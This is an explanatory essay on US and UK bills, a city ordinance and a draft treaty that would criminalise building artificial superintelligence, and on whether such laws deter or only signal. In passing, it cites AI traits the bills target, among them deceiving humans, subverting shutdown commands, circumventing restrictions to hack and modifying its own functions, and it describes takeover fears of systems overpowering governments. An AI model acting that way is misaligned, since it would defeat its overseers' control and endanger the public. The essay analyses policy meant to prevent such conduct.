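# Criminalising dangerous AI development: whether criminal labels deter or only signal

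## What it means to make AI development a crime

Proposals to criminalise dangerous AI development would make it an offence to build certain AI systems, whatever the builder meant to do with them. The main target is artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that exceeds human ability across most domains. In September 2026, lawmakers in the United States and the United Kingdom introduced bills to ban it, and the American bill carries a prison sentence of up to 20 years. Supporters hope such a law would stop companies from building ASI, but critics doubt it would do more than express disapproval.

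A chief executive whose AI company has the chips, staff and money to start training a forbidden system next month already answers to her board, investors and customers. She also knows that a competitor may go ahead if she does not. A criminal statute would give her reason to ask whether anyone could detect the training run, whether a prosecutor would bring a case, whether she or the company would be punished, and whether the law would restrain her competitors too. Under the US bill, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, individuals who recklessly breached certain provisions could go to prison, while others could face a ten-year ban from the industry. Recklessness means, roughly, knowing of a serious risk and going ahead anyway, so she could commit the crime without wanting to build a superintelligence.

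### Why ban a system before it does harm

Criminal law mostly punishes people who have already done harm or tried to. The argument for acting earlier with ASI is that the harm might leave nobody able to respond. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a member of the UK House of Lords, made this case in February 2026 in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*. He cited a warning from the UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests AI models, of a possible "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control over advanced AI systems". Andrea Miotti, whose non-profit ControlAI drafted the British bill, goes further. His *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* describes swarms of autonomous systems that could overpower governments, and argues that slowing development would not remove the threat. If they are right, a law against causing the catastrophe is useless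 because no court would be left to enforce it, so the law has to prohibit building ASI in the first place.

Del Schlangen objected in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) that the US bill appears to ban systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done, and that by its sponsors' description it would cover models already in use. In Indiana Public Media's *Mocked city council ‘superintelligence’ ban aims to spur action elsewhere* (2026), Fred Cate, a law professor at Indiana University, compared a local ban on superintelligence to an ordinance against drugs that are "too strong". Both objections bear on whether a ban could work, since an executive can only avoid breaking the law if she can tell what it prohibits. They don't address whether superintelligence would be dangerous.

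### Crimes, regulatory bans and the liability of states

A criminal label is a statement in a law, treaty or resolution that an act is a crime, whether or not the statement carries a penalty or a court can enforce it. This definition is deliberately broad, covering both resolutions that no court will ever apply and statutes that send people to prison every year.

A government can forbid the same act without calling it a crime. S. 2938, a 2025 US Senate bill (text on Congress.wiki), would bar anyone from deploying an advanced AI system in interstate or foreign commerce without first meeting the bill's requirements for developers. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three other US bills that would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One of them, the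 MONITOR Act, would require approval before any advanced model could be released.

An executive's company can pay a civil fine out of its own funds and treat it as a cost of doing business, but it cannot serve a prison sentence for her. In American and English courts, however, prosecutors must prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt, whereas a regulator seeking a civil penalty usually has to show only that the breach was more likely than not. That difference could matter a good deal for an offence as hard to define as building a superintelligence, because making it a crime may increase the punishment but reduce the chance that anyone is punished.

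If a treaty banned ASI and a government let a company on its territory train one, other states could invoke state responsibility, which is a state's liability under international law for breaking an obligation. The offending state would have to stop the breach and make reparation, for instance by paying compensation, but this is not criminal punishment. The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts and codifies international rules, included "international crimes" of states in a 1976 draft but left the category out of its final articles in 2001.

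Individual criminal liability means that a specific person can be prosecuted and punished. A treaty that binds only states does not create this liability. It would apply to an AI company's executive only once her own government passed a law to carry it out, and a government that wanted her company to win the race might delay passing that law.

### Four grades of criminal label

Very different arrangements share the word "crime". They fall into four grades, in rising order of what stands behind the word:

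1. A declaration that an act is a crime. In 1961 the UN General Assembly declared that any state using nuclear weapons commits "a crime against mankind and civilization". The resolution set no penalty and named no court. An act that a text calls a crime in this bare way is a declaratory offence.
2. A treaty duty on states to criminalise the act. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 obliges each member state to enact penal legislation against the activities that the treaty forbids. A chemist who breaks the ban has national prosecutors to fear, provided that the state has done what it promised.
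3. A statute with penalties. The Logan Act of 1799 threatens Americans who negotiate with foreign governments without authority with up to three years in prison. In more than two centuries prosecutors have obtained two indictments under it and no convictions.
4. A statute with penalties, inspectors and a willing prosecutor. US securities law sets a maximum of 20 years in prison for individuals who wilfully violate it. The Securities and Exchange Commission watches the markets for suspicious trades, and federal prosecutors regularly take insider traders to court. In 2011 a judge sentenced the hedge fund manager Raj Rajaratnam to 11 years.

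Securities law and the US superintelligence bill have the same maximum sentence, so sentence length cannot explain why one crime is enforced and another lies dormant. The bill's sponsors plainly want enforcement. In their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar promise a federal agency that would monitor the most capable AI systems at every stage of their life. That agency does not exist yet, and until it had staff and technical tools, the ban would be closer to the dormant Logan Act than to securities law. Enforcement would also depend on prosecutors' willingness to bring cases. A president who disliked the ban could leave it on the books and bring none. The Standard noted that the Trump administration has already ruled out a milder step, mandatory licensing before new models are released.

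### Deterring and signalling

Deterrence means refraining from an act for fear of punishment. A new law does not deter an executive who has already cancelled a training run because it cost too much, even if the law passes soon after the cancellation. The fear depends on the certainty of punishment, meaning the probability that an offender is punished, and on its severity. Theorists have long argued over how certainty and severity combine, but a law needs some of each to deter.

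On 4 November 2026 the city council of Bloomington, Indiana, voted to prohibit the distribution and deployment of superintelligence within the city, but the punishment is neither severe nor certain. The law imposes fines and is not a criminal statute, but it raises the same questions about deterrence. According to RedState's *Bloomington Drew a Line for Superintelligent AI. Now Try Enforcing It* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, the city could fine a continuing violation up to $2,500 a day. That is about $912,500 a year, a negligible sum for a large AI company. The same piece pointed out that the council had not explained how the city would test a suspect system or get hold of one run by a company in another state. Dave Rollo, the councilmember who wrote the ordinance, largely agrees. He told Indiana Public Media that the ban is not currently enforceable and that daily fines on OpenAI, the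 maker of ChatGPT, would make no difference.

The threat of prison could deter an AI executive who is not deterred by the danger of the technology, as long as she believes that prosecutors would come for her. Some people doubt that even a long sentence would add much for those who already think the technology may kill them. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* quotes a post by Evan Hubinger, who works on aligning Anthropic's models with human interests, in which he puts the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Prison could still add something, probably because an executive who expects a competitor to build the system anyway doesn't think her own restraint would prevent the catastrophe. She can avoid prison by holding back, whatever the competitor does.

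Laws also influence people who give no thought to the penalty, by signalling which conduct is right, wrong or expected. The resulting change in behaviour is called an expressive effect. In the executive's company, it might start with engineers who had private doubts about the project and would now have a public reason to refuse it. The company's lawyers and lenders might also not want to be associated with a crime. Some AI workers are at least open to this. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) includes statements from OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees endorsing the US bill. But these employees wanted a ban before any law existed, so their endorsement is weak evidence of how a law would affect colleagues who did not.

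Signalling means conveying a government's or legislator's position to others, whether or not anyone acts differently as a result. Much of the current legislation is easiest to understand as signalling. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), even if the US bill fails, its introduction shows that Senator Sanders sees an audience for much more aggressive AI policy. The British bill is a private member's bill, introduced by an individual MP without government backing. According to Mondaq, such bills rarely become law, and MPs often use them to raise awareness and put pressure on ministers.

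A criminal law can both deter and signal, and the signal itself can change behaviour by changing what people expect of each other. Hunt describes AI companies as racing because each feels compelled to keep up with the rest, and reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in Davos that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries followed suit. If a statute convinced someone in that position that the others would stop, it would remove his reason to race, even if he did not fear the penalty.

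Deterrence matters here because an executive could reasonably expect even a reckless competitor to hold back if that competitor faced a real prospect of prison. A criminal label without that threat might be enough among companies that all wanted to stop and were only waiting for one another, but it would do much less if one of them preferred to win. National borders make this harder. An American statute gives an American executive no assurance about a laboratory in China, which is why the sponsors of both bills also want an international ban.

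Rollo rejects the charge that Bloomington's ordinance was performative. He told Indiana Public Media that hundreds of cities with similar laws would force legislators at higher levels to take the subject seriously. On this account, the ordinance is a signal to politicians, and a law with real penalties would come later. Cate expects the ordinance to accomplish "virtually nothing", and says that everyone he sent the news to laughed. Ridicule is a real risk for this strategy, because if people laugh at one ban, companies could conclude that such bans are safe to ignore. It is far too early to say which man is right.

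### What kind of evidence exists

As of early December 2026, no country had a ban on developing ASI in force. Miotti calls the British bill of September 2026 the first in the world to prohibit superintelligence. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reported that the government said a ban is not the right approach, although more than 70 MPs and peers had asked the prime minister to back it. In early November the US bill was still in committee in both chambers. The Democrats won control of both in that month's midterm elections, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, found it unclear what shape their AI legislation would take. The Bloomington ordinance comes nearest to an exception, but it covers distribution and deployment, so a company could train a superintelligence in the city without breaking it. The ordinance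 also needed the mayor's signature before it could take effect.

No one has observed how an AI executive makes decisions under such a law, so all the evidence on its effects is indirect. The texts of bills and draft treaties show what a prosecutor could charge, and legal and economic theory suggests how people might respond. The longest historical record concerns aggressive war, which states began to call a crime in the 1920s. Statistical studies compare countries that joined treaties or accepted international courts with countries that did not, while case histories follow earlier bans on trades, weapons and lines of research. Experiments and field studies test how people respond to ordinary domestic laws, mostly with much smaller stakes. The most closely related evidence is how AI companies and chip smugglers behave under existing laws, but those laws forbid other things, and most of their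 penalties would harm a company far less than losing its main project.

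## What the AI bills and draft treaties say

The American and British bills would outlaw both superintelligence and certain steps towards it. A company is more likely to take one of those steps next year than to finish a system that everyone agrees is superintelligent.

### The American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate) on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill defines artificial superintelligence as a system that either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

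Sanders and Casar seem to have narrowed the definition in those three weeks. Their earlier summary included systems that matched human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. Their later press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, requires a system to exceed human performance across "most domains". A company could more easily argue that its current model falls outside the later definition.

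That argument would do little to help the company, because the bill also bans systems with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six. According to Reason, one is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. The sponsors' first announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), also gave subverting shutdown commands as an example of an ability that would bring a system under the ban.

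No person may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of the listed traits. The ban also covers people who never write code. An investor who pays for a training run could be funding a banned system, and a cloud company that stores the finished model could be possessing one. Deployment includes internal use, so a laboratory could not avoid the ban by keeping the model for its own researchers.

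A separate provision would pause the development of advanced AI, which the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines as systems trained with 10^25 or more computing operations. That threshold is not high by 2026 standards. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about twice as many operations to train GPT-4, released in March 2023. The pause would start at once and last until the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, Stan reports, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department, and would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release.

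Under this arrangement, a president who opposed the law could decline to staff the department. The pause would then remain legally in force indefinitely, with no agency to detect violations.

Recklessness is enough for a conviction. According to the press release, the penalties also apply to anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the pause or the prohibitions. The 20-year maximum applies only in some cases, according to the Los Angeles Times.

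Companies face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently stops it from doing business. Most American companies get their charters from a state such as Delaware, so a federal power to dissolve them would be unusual. Withdrawing the new federal AI charter would probably be simpler, and it would have much the same effect on a company that only makes AI.

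If both chambers don't pass the bill before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, the sponsors wanted Democrats to make it a top priority if the party won both chambers, which it now has. But President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence", and overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each chamber.

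### The comparison with nuclear weapons

The AI bill's 20-year maximum sentence is shorter than the minimum for building an atomic weapon, although the bill's sponsors describe it as "similar to existing penalties related to unlawfully developing nuclear weapons". Section 92 of the Atomic Energy Act makes it a crime to knowingly take part in developing, making or possessing an atomic weapon without authority, and section 222 punishes that crime with 25 years to life in prison.

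Other nuclear offences carry lighter sentences. Someone who wilfully runs a reactor without a licence faces up to ten years, or life if they meant to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. A separate federal statute, which the sponsors may have had in mind, sets a 20-year maximum for helping the nuclear weapons programme of a foreign terrorist power.

The American AI bill could send an executive to prison for recklessness, whereas a person breaks section 92 only by acting knowingly. The nuclear offence is also easier to recognise. The Atomic Energy Act defines an atomic weapon as a device whose principal purpose is to serve as a weapon or to help develop one, so an engineer on a bomb project knows what the device is for. An AI model has no single purpose, so the bill has to define the crime by what the model can do, which its builders may not find out until they test it.

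### The British bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, presented the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill to the House of Commons on 8 September 2026. ControlAI wrote it with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to the group's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. ControlAI published its draft before Sobel presented the bill, so the parliamentary version may differ in detail.

ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines ASI by the damage it could do rather than by comparison with human minds. An ASI system is one that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. This definition would exclude a system that outperformed every scientist in the country if the authorities could still control it,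 but might include a much narrower system that was extremely good at hacking.

This is a criminal statute, although its title is about security. Anyone who intentionally works to develop ASI or facilitate its development, or who acts with "reckless disregard" for the risk of doing so, commits an offence. An individual could go to prison for life. It would be no defence that the project was meant to produce benefits, that it followed a voluntary safety code, or that it was a sideline to other research.

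The draft also uses a wider idea of recklessness than English criminal law normally does. Since the House of Lords decided *R v G* in 2003, English courts have generally asked whether the defendant was aware of the risk. Under the draft, a developer could be guilty if she "failed to give due consideration" to a substantial risk that a reasonable person with her knowledge and resources would have taken seriously. An executive who never thought about the danger could therefore be convicted, which gives executives a reason to commission tests that might reveal it.

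A company would face a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever was greater. If the offence continued, a court could add a daily fine of up to 5% of average daily turnover. A company with a turnover of £36.5 billion a year, or £100 million a day, could be fined up to £3.65 billion, plus up to £5 million for each day the offence continued. Under the forfeiture rule, the court would also have to confiscate the model, its training data, the code and the hardware, and normally order their destruction. Investors in a race for superintelligence might accept the fines, but would find forfeiture harder to accept.

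Junior staff could be liable too. An individual who is partly responsible for a company's offence, or who takes part in activities that contribute to it, counts as having committed it. To escape liability, she would have to show that she did not intend to take part in such activities, could not reasonably have known about them, and took all reasonable steps to avoid them. An engineer who knew what the project was for would fail that test. However, the court would have to consider her role and seniority in sentencing.

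ControlAI also tries to make detection more likely. Under its draft, the Home Secretary could send inspectors into company premises to test AI systems, and the company could not record the tests. Suppliers of computing power would have to report customers they suspected of an offence. Whistleblowers who acted in good faith and had taken reasonable steps to prevent breaches would be immune from prosecution. These provisions would do more than the life sentence to make punishment certain, though the government would still need inspectors who knew what to look for.

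The offences cover only work done in the United Kingdom, but a laboratory could not avoid them just by renting a data centre abroad. The law would still apply if a substantial part of the technical or organisational work took place in the UK. To fall outside it, a London company would probably have to move its researchers as well as its chips, and some companies might do so.

The draft also contains a cross-referencing error. Developers who ignore safety precautions set by the Home Secretary would commit an offence, but the later section that sets the fine cites the wrong subsection, one about the Home Secretary's duty to review the rules. Parliament could easily correct this. If it didn't, defence lawyers could argue that the offence had no penalty.

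The Commons scheduled the bill's second reading, the first debate on its principles, for Friday 13 November 2026. By then the government had declined to back it, though Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that ministers were exploring narrower measures against risks to national security. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, private members' bills usually fail for lack of parliamentary time. Writing for PoliticsHome, Sobel presented the bill largely as a way to compel ministers to reckon with the threat, and argued that Britain should put AI safety on the agenda when it chairs the G20 in 2027.

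### Why drafters punish the steps

A precursor offence is the crime of taking a step towards a feared harm. Criminal law already has many such offences. In Britain, a person who prepares an act of terrorism can go to prison for life even if no attack takes place.

Drafters of AI laws turn to precursor offences partly because they worry that no court would survive a catastrophe, and partly because the main offence would be hard to prove. To convict someone of building ASI under the British definition, a prosecutor would have to show that the system could defeat the police or the armed forces. Without letting the system try, the prosecutor would have to rely on expert predictions, and the defence would find experts who disagreed. It is much easier to show that a model can break into a test network or that it ran a series of AI experiments without supervision. A precursor offence also applies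 earlier, while the executive can still cancel the project without losing much.

This approach makes the law less clear, and how much less depends on which step the drafters choose. A threshold based on computing power is the clearest, because engineers can calculate the number of operations before they start a training run. The executive would know when she approved the budget whether the run would cross the American bill's threshold of 10^25 operations. But computing power is a crude measure of danger. As training methods improve, developers can build an equally capable model with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold gradually lets more dangerous systems through.

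A dangerous capability is closer to what worries the drafters, but it is harder to foresee. Developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, and by then they may already have developed and possessed a banned system. Capabilities also come in degrees. Almost any chatbot can deceive a human in some sense, such as by bluffing in a card game, and the sponsors probably do not want to imprison people for that.

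ControlAI's more detailed draft lists four "precursor skills": attacking computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing high-risk technology such as weapons. A skill counts only if the system can use it without meaningful human direction. Manipulation must also be such that it could lead people into conduct that foreseeably causes serious harm or endangers the public, so these limits would exclude the bluffing chatbot.

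It is still unclear what is illegal, because the draft mainly penalises improvement in these skills. If a developer's work produces a "material" improvement, the court presumes that there was a substantial risk of developing ASI. An improvement is material if a qualified evaluator would consider it a "meaningful increase" in the skill, and evaluators could easily disagree about that. The Home Secretary may publish numerical thresholds, but they would count only as evidence. A company that stayed below all of them would have a good argument in court but could still lose.

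In the United States, a court could strike down the offence as too vague. The Constitution requires a criminal law to give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that covered crimes involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury", because judges had to guess how risky a typical version of each crime was. A defendant could challenge the phrase "could lead to" superintelligence on similar grounds. The prosecution would reply that the list of six traits tells developers what to avoid. That reply seems fairly strong for weapons design and hacking, but weaker for deception.

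### Whether the ban covers today's AI

Del Schlangen argues in Reason that if the bill's sponsors are right about the technology, leading AI companies would be breaking the law on the day it took effect. The sponsors said in their September press release that current models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI", and both abilities are on the bill's list of banned traits. Schlangen allows that people could argue over whether a model "greatly" accelerates research, but points out that the word "automate" has no such qualification.

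The sponsors do not seem to regard this as a mistake. In the same release, Casar said the bill would "immediately halt other dangerous AI capabilities", and gave developing biochemical weapons and developing new AI as examples. According to Roll Call, he also told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. The new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a company might be able to keep a model once it had removed the banned capability.

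This answers the criticism of careless drafting, but a practical problem remains. Companies commonly train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but a model that refuses to hack may still be able to, so this training might not satisfy a bill that bans the capacity itself. If the capacity could not be removed, the company and everyone else with a copy would have to destroy the model or break the law. Prosecutors could not charge everyone who kept a copy, so an executive might reasonably think she was unlikely to be charged.

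Some people who share the sponsors' fears also find the bill too blunt. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said Sanders and Casar "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously", but he called for a more measured approach and did not endorse the ban.

The British draft is more lenient towards existing models. It contains no offence of possessing a model with a precursor skill, so a company could keep its current systems as long as they were not themselves ASI. The legal risk would begin with the next model, if it was meaningfully better at hacking or manipulation. The draft also gives developers some protection. The Home Secretary must keep the burden of the safety precautions proportionate to the risk and must explain to Parliament why they go no further than necessary. A developer who discovered a dangerous capability by accident could report it under a scheme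 meant to remove the fear of prosecution, provided she had taken the required precautions.

### Casar's narrower bill

Since the midterm elections, Casar has focused on recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems design and build better AI systems. He posted "Ban RSI" in early November. Reason reports that a day earlier, the non-profit evaluator METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. In an interview released on 11 November, Casar said a "skinny bill" against RSI would be an important priority in the new Congress and might attract some Republican support.

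When the interviewer asked how such a ban would work, Casar pointed to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, but the act leaves much of that question open. He had told reporters in September that it targeted recursive self-improvement, yet the term appears in it only once, without a definition. The closest it comes to defining the term is the trait of automating or greatly accelerating AI research, which could cover anything from a self-directed research system to a tool that tidies up an engineer's code.

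ControlAI's draft is more precise. It criminalises pursuing "automated AI research and development", with the same penalties as for developing ASI, up to life in prison. The offence covers trying to enable AI systems to carry out a substantial part of AI research with "material autonomy". A system has material autonomy if it sets or strongly influences the aims, designs or methods of the research, and no human has specified or approved them before each material stage.

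An executive could apply that test to her own laboratory, which is an advantage over the American wording, but she could also game it. If an engineer approved every experiment that an AI system proposed, the laboratory could claim that a human had authorised each stage, even though the system did nearly all the intellectual work. A narrow bill would need some way to distinguish real review from automatic approval, perhaps by requiring the approver to record reasons that an inspector could check.

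### Treaties that bind states

The American bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements and to use export controls against the development of ASI abroad. The British draft is more specific and would require the Home Secretary to seek a treaty prohibiting ASI development worldwide, with monitoring, inspections and measures to induce reluctant states to join. The treaty terms it lists do not include a duty on states to prosecute individuals.

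In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The draft proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would track AI chips, restrict dangerous research and ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the American bill's threshold.

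The central duty in MIRI's draft is that states "prohibit and prevent" the development of ASI. A government could meet that duty by imposing prison sentences, licensing data centres or seizing chips. Unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, the draft leaves that choice to governments. This makes some sense, since MIRI's plan depends mostly on controlling hardware, and a state that controls the chips has less need to deter the people who use them.

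None of these texts makes building ASI a crime for which an international court could try a person. The obvious forum would be the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. The ICC can act when a national government is unwilling to prosecute, which would be useful if that government wanted its own company to build ASI first. But adding a crime requires amending the court's founding treaty, and member states that reject the amendment can exempt their nationals and territory. The United States and China, where most of the leading AI companies are based, are not members. Britain is, so a British executive might face a risk of prosecution that her American and Chinese competitors did not.

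The table sets the AI texts beside the nuclear offence that the American sponsors use as their comparison.

| Text | Forbidden act | Mental state | Maximum penalty | Who would prosecute | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US) | Developing or deploying ASI; developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with a precursor trait; breaking the pause | Intent or recklessness | 20 years in prison; "corporate death penalty" | Federal prosecutors | Not passed; lapses in January 2027 |
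| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill (UK), ControlAI draft | Developing ASI or facilitating its development | Intent or recklessness, including failure to consider the risk | Life in prison; for companies, the greater of £18 million and 10% of turnover, plus daily fines; forfeiture | Ordinary public prosecutors | No government support; second reading scheduled for 13 November |
| Same draft, automated AI research | Pursuing AI research by systems with material autonomy | Intent | Same as for developing ASI | Ordinary public prosecutors | Same bill |
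| Casar's "skinny bill" (US) | Recursive self-improvement, not yet defined | Not yet drafted | Not yet drafted | Not yet drafted | Proposed in an interview |
| MIRI draft agreement | A state's failure to prohibit and prevent ASI development | Left to national law | Left to national law | National authorities, if their law makes it a crime | No state has adopted it |
| Atomic Energy Act, section 92 (US) | Developing, making or possessing an atomic weapon without authority | Knowledge | Life in prison, with a 25-year minimum | Federal prosecutors | In force |

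## How an offence works when no penalty is written

Both AI bills provide for long prison sentences, but diplomats negotiating a worldwide ban might have to accept weaker terms. Governments that cannot agree on a sentence, a court or inspections may still agree to call something a crime. If they called developing superintelligence a crime without agreeing on the rest, an AI executive would want to know whether anyone could prosecute her.

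### No crime and no punishment without law

Her lawyers would start with the principle of legality. A court may convict someone only of an act that was already a crime when they committed it, and may impose only a punishment that the law allowed at the time. The principle protects people from governments that invent crimes after the event, but it also weakens any prohibition that calls an act a crime without setting a penalty.

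American federal courts strictly apply the rule that a statute must define a crime and its punishment. In 1806 a Connecticut newspaper accused the president and Congress of secretly voting to give Napoleon $2 million in return for permission to make a treaty with Spain. Prosecutors charged the publishers with libel, although no federal statute then made that a crime. Such charges were not unusual. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *U.S. v. Hudson and Goodwin*, many early federal judges assumed that they could try offences that existed only in case law going back to the English courts. The US Supreme Court ended the practice in 1812 in *United States v. Hudson and Goodwin*. The majority held that Congress must first make an act a crime, attach a punishment to it and say which court can try it. If the United States joined a treaty that merely called ASI development a crime, Congress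 would have done none of these things, so federal prosecutors could not charge anyone with it.

A missing penalty is less of a problem in English courts. Judges developed the crime of perverting the course of justice, and because no statute sets a maximum sentence, they can impose up to life imprisonment. The drafting error in ControlAI's bill, which leaves one offence without a fine, might therefore not make that offence unenforceable. But English judges no longer create new crimes, and a treaty does not change English criminal law unless Parliament legislates. An executive in London would therefore be as safe from prosecution under a bare declaration as one in California.

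Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds Britain and 45 other countries, is slightly less restrictive. It forbids convicting anyone for an act that was not an offence "under national or international law" when they committed it, and it forbids a heavier penalty than the one that applied at the time. Governments cannot suspend it even in an emergency, as e-lawresources' *Article 7 European Convention on Human Rights* notes. But because the article includes international law, an act can count as a crime under Article 7 before any national parliament has made it one.

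Vasiliy Kononov commanded Soviet partisans who attacked a Latvian village in 1944 and killed nine people, including a pregnant woman who burned to death. Latvia convicted him of war crimes 60 years later, and he complained that his acts had not been crimes at the time. The European Court of Human Rights upheld the conviction in 2010. The dissenting judges, whose opinion appears on Lexploria, understood the majority to have found a legal basis only in international law. That law set no clear punishment, but the court's *Article 7 International crimes* (2024), a guide by its registry, explains that a national court could take the punishment from its own criminal law. The Nuremberg judges had dealt with a similar gap in 1946. So a missing penalty does not always prevent punishment, at least when the crime is well established.

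The International Criminal Court has the opposite problem, because its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, sets penalties for every crime it lists but does not list ASI development. Public.Law's *Art. 77. Applicable penalties* gives prison terms of up to 30 years, or life in extremely grave cases, plus fines and forfeiture. States that added ASI development to the statute would not need to negotiate a sentence. Until they added it, Article 23 would allow punishment only under the statute, and Article 22 would stop judges from extending an existing crime by analogy. Training a model, for instance, is not a crime against humanity, which requires a widespread or systematic attack on civilians.

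### From treaty to prison cell

Imprisoning someone for an international crime usually takes four steps. States agree on a treaty that names the act, their parliaments pass penal laws against it, a court obtains jurisdiction over the suspect, and somebody arrests her and hands her over.

The Genocide Convention of 1948 makes genocide a crime under international law but sets no sentence. Under Article V, states promise to pass the necessary legislation and provide "effective penalties", which each legislature chooses. For genocide that did not involve killing, Britain's act of 1969 set a maximum of 14 years in prison, and the American statute of 1988 set a maximum of 20.

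The four Geneva Conventions of 1949, which protect the wounded, prisoners and civilians in war, also oblige states to provide effective penal sanctions for "grave breaches" such as wilful killing and torture, without setting prison terms. They go further by requiring states to search for suspects of any nationality and either try them or hand them to another member state that will.

The process can stop at any step. Australia ratified the Genocide Convention in 1949 but did not make genocide a crime under its own law until 2002. Before then, a group of Aboriginal Australians tried to have the prime minister and other politicians charged with genocide. In *Nulyarimma v Thompson* (1999), the Federal Court refused because Parliament had never created the offence. The United States signed the convention in 1948 but took 40 years to pass its statute, and until then no American could have faced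 a federal charge of genocide.

Jurisdiction is the next obstacle. The ICC can normally act only if the crime took place in a member state or the suspect is a citizen of one, although the UN Security Council can refer other cases to it. The United States and China both have a veto on the Council, so either could block a referral of its own AI executives.

Finally, the ICC has no police force. South Africa ratified the Rome Statute in November 2000 and passed a law in 2002 to carry it out. When Sudan's president Omar al-Bashir, whom the ICC wanted for genocide, visited in June 2015, a South African court ordered the government to keep him in the country. The government did not arrest him and let him fly home.

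### Labels that remained declarations

The UN General Assembly's *Declaration on the prohibition of the use of nuclear and thermo-nuclear weapons* (resolution 1653, 1961) never got past the first step. It passed by 55 votes to 20, with 26 abstentions. The Soviet Union voted for it, but the other three nuclear powers of the time, the United States, Britain and France, voted against. Resolutions of this kind are recommendations, so the label did not bind the governments that rejected it.

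The UN General Assembly also directed the accusation at "any State" that used the weapons, and no court tries states for crimes. A general who ordered a nuclear strike would not have been a criminal under this wording. The Assembly seems to have understood that its work was unfinished, because it asked the Secretary-General to find out whether governments would attend a conference to sign a convention.

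Twenty years later, the UN General Assembly's *Declaration on the Prevention of Nuclear Catastrophe* (1981), adopted as Resolution 36/100, included individuals too. It declared that "States and statesmen" who were first to use nuclear weapons would commit the gravest crime against humanity. According to a committee report, the UN General Assembly's *Prévention d'une catastrophe nucléaire* (1981), the Soviet foreign minister had requested the agenda item. The declaration's focus on first use suited Moscow, since NATO reserved the right to answer a conventional Soviet attack with nuclear weapons. The declaration passed by 82 votes to 19, with 41 abstentions. It named no court, and probably did more to embarrass Western governments than to warn their leaders of prosecution.

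Repeated use might still have turned the label into customary international law, which binds states without a treaty but requires consistent practice by states that believe they are legally obliged to follow it. In its 1996 advisory opinion, *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons*, the International Court of Justice found by eleven votes to three that no comprehensive and universal ban on these weapons existed. The court accepted that the yearly resolutions recalling resolution 1653 showed a widespread desire for a ban, but some states' continued reliance on nuclear deterrence prevented a customary rule from forming. The court also concluded, on its president's casting vote, that using nuclear weapons would generally be unlawful, but it based this conclusion on the ordinary laws of war, such as the rule against attacking civilians.

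A label on ASI would have the same problem if the United States and China rejected it. It might never bind either country, even if most of the world repeated it every year.

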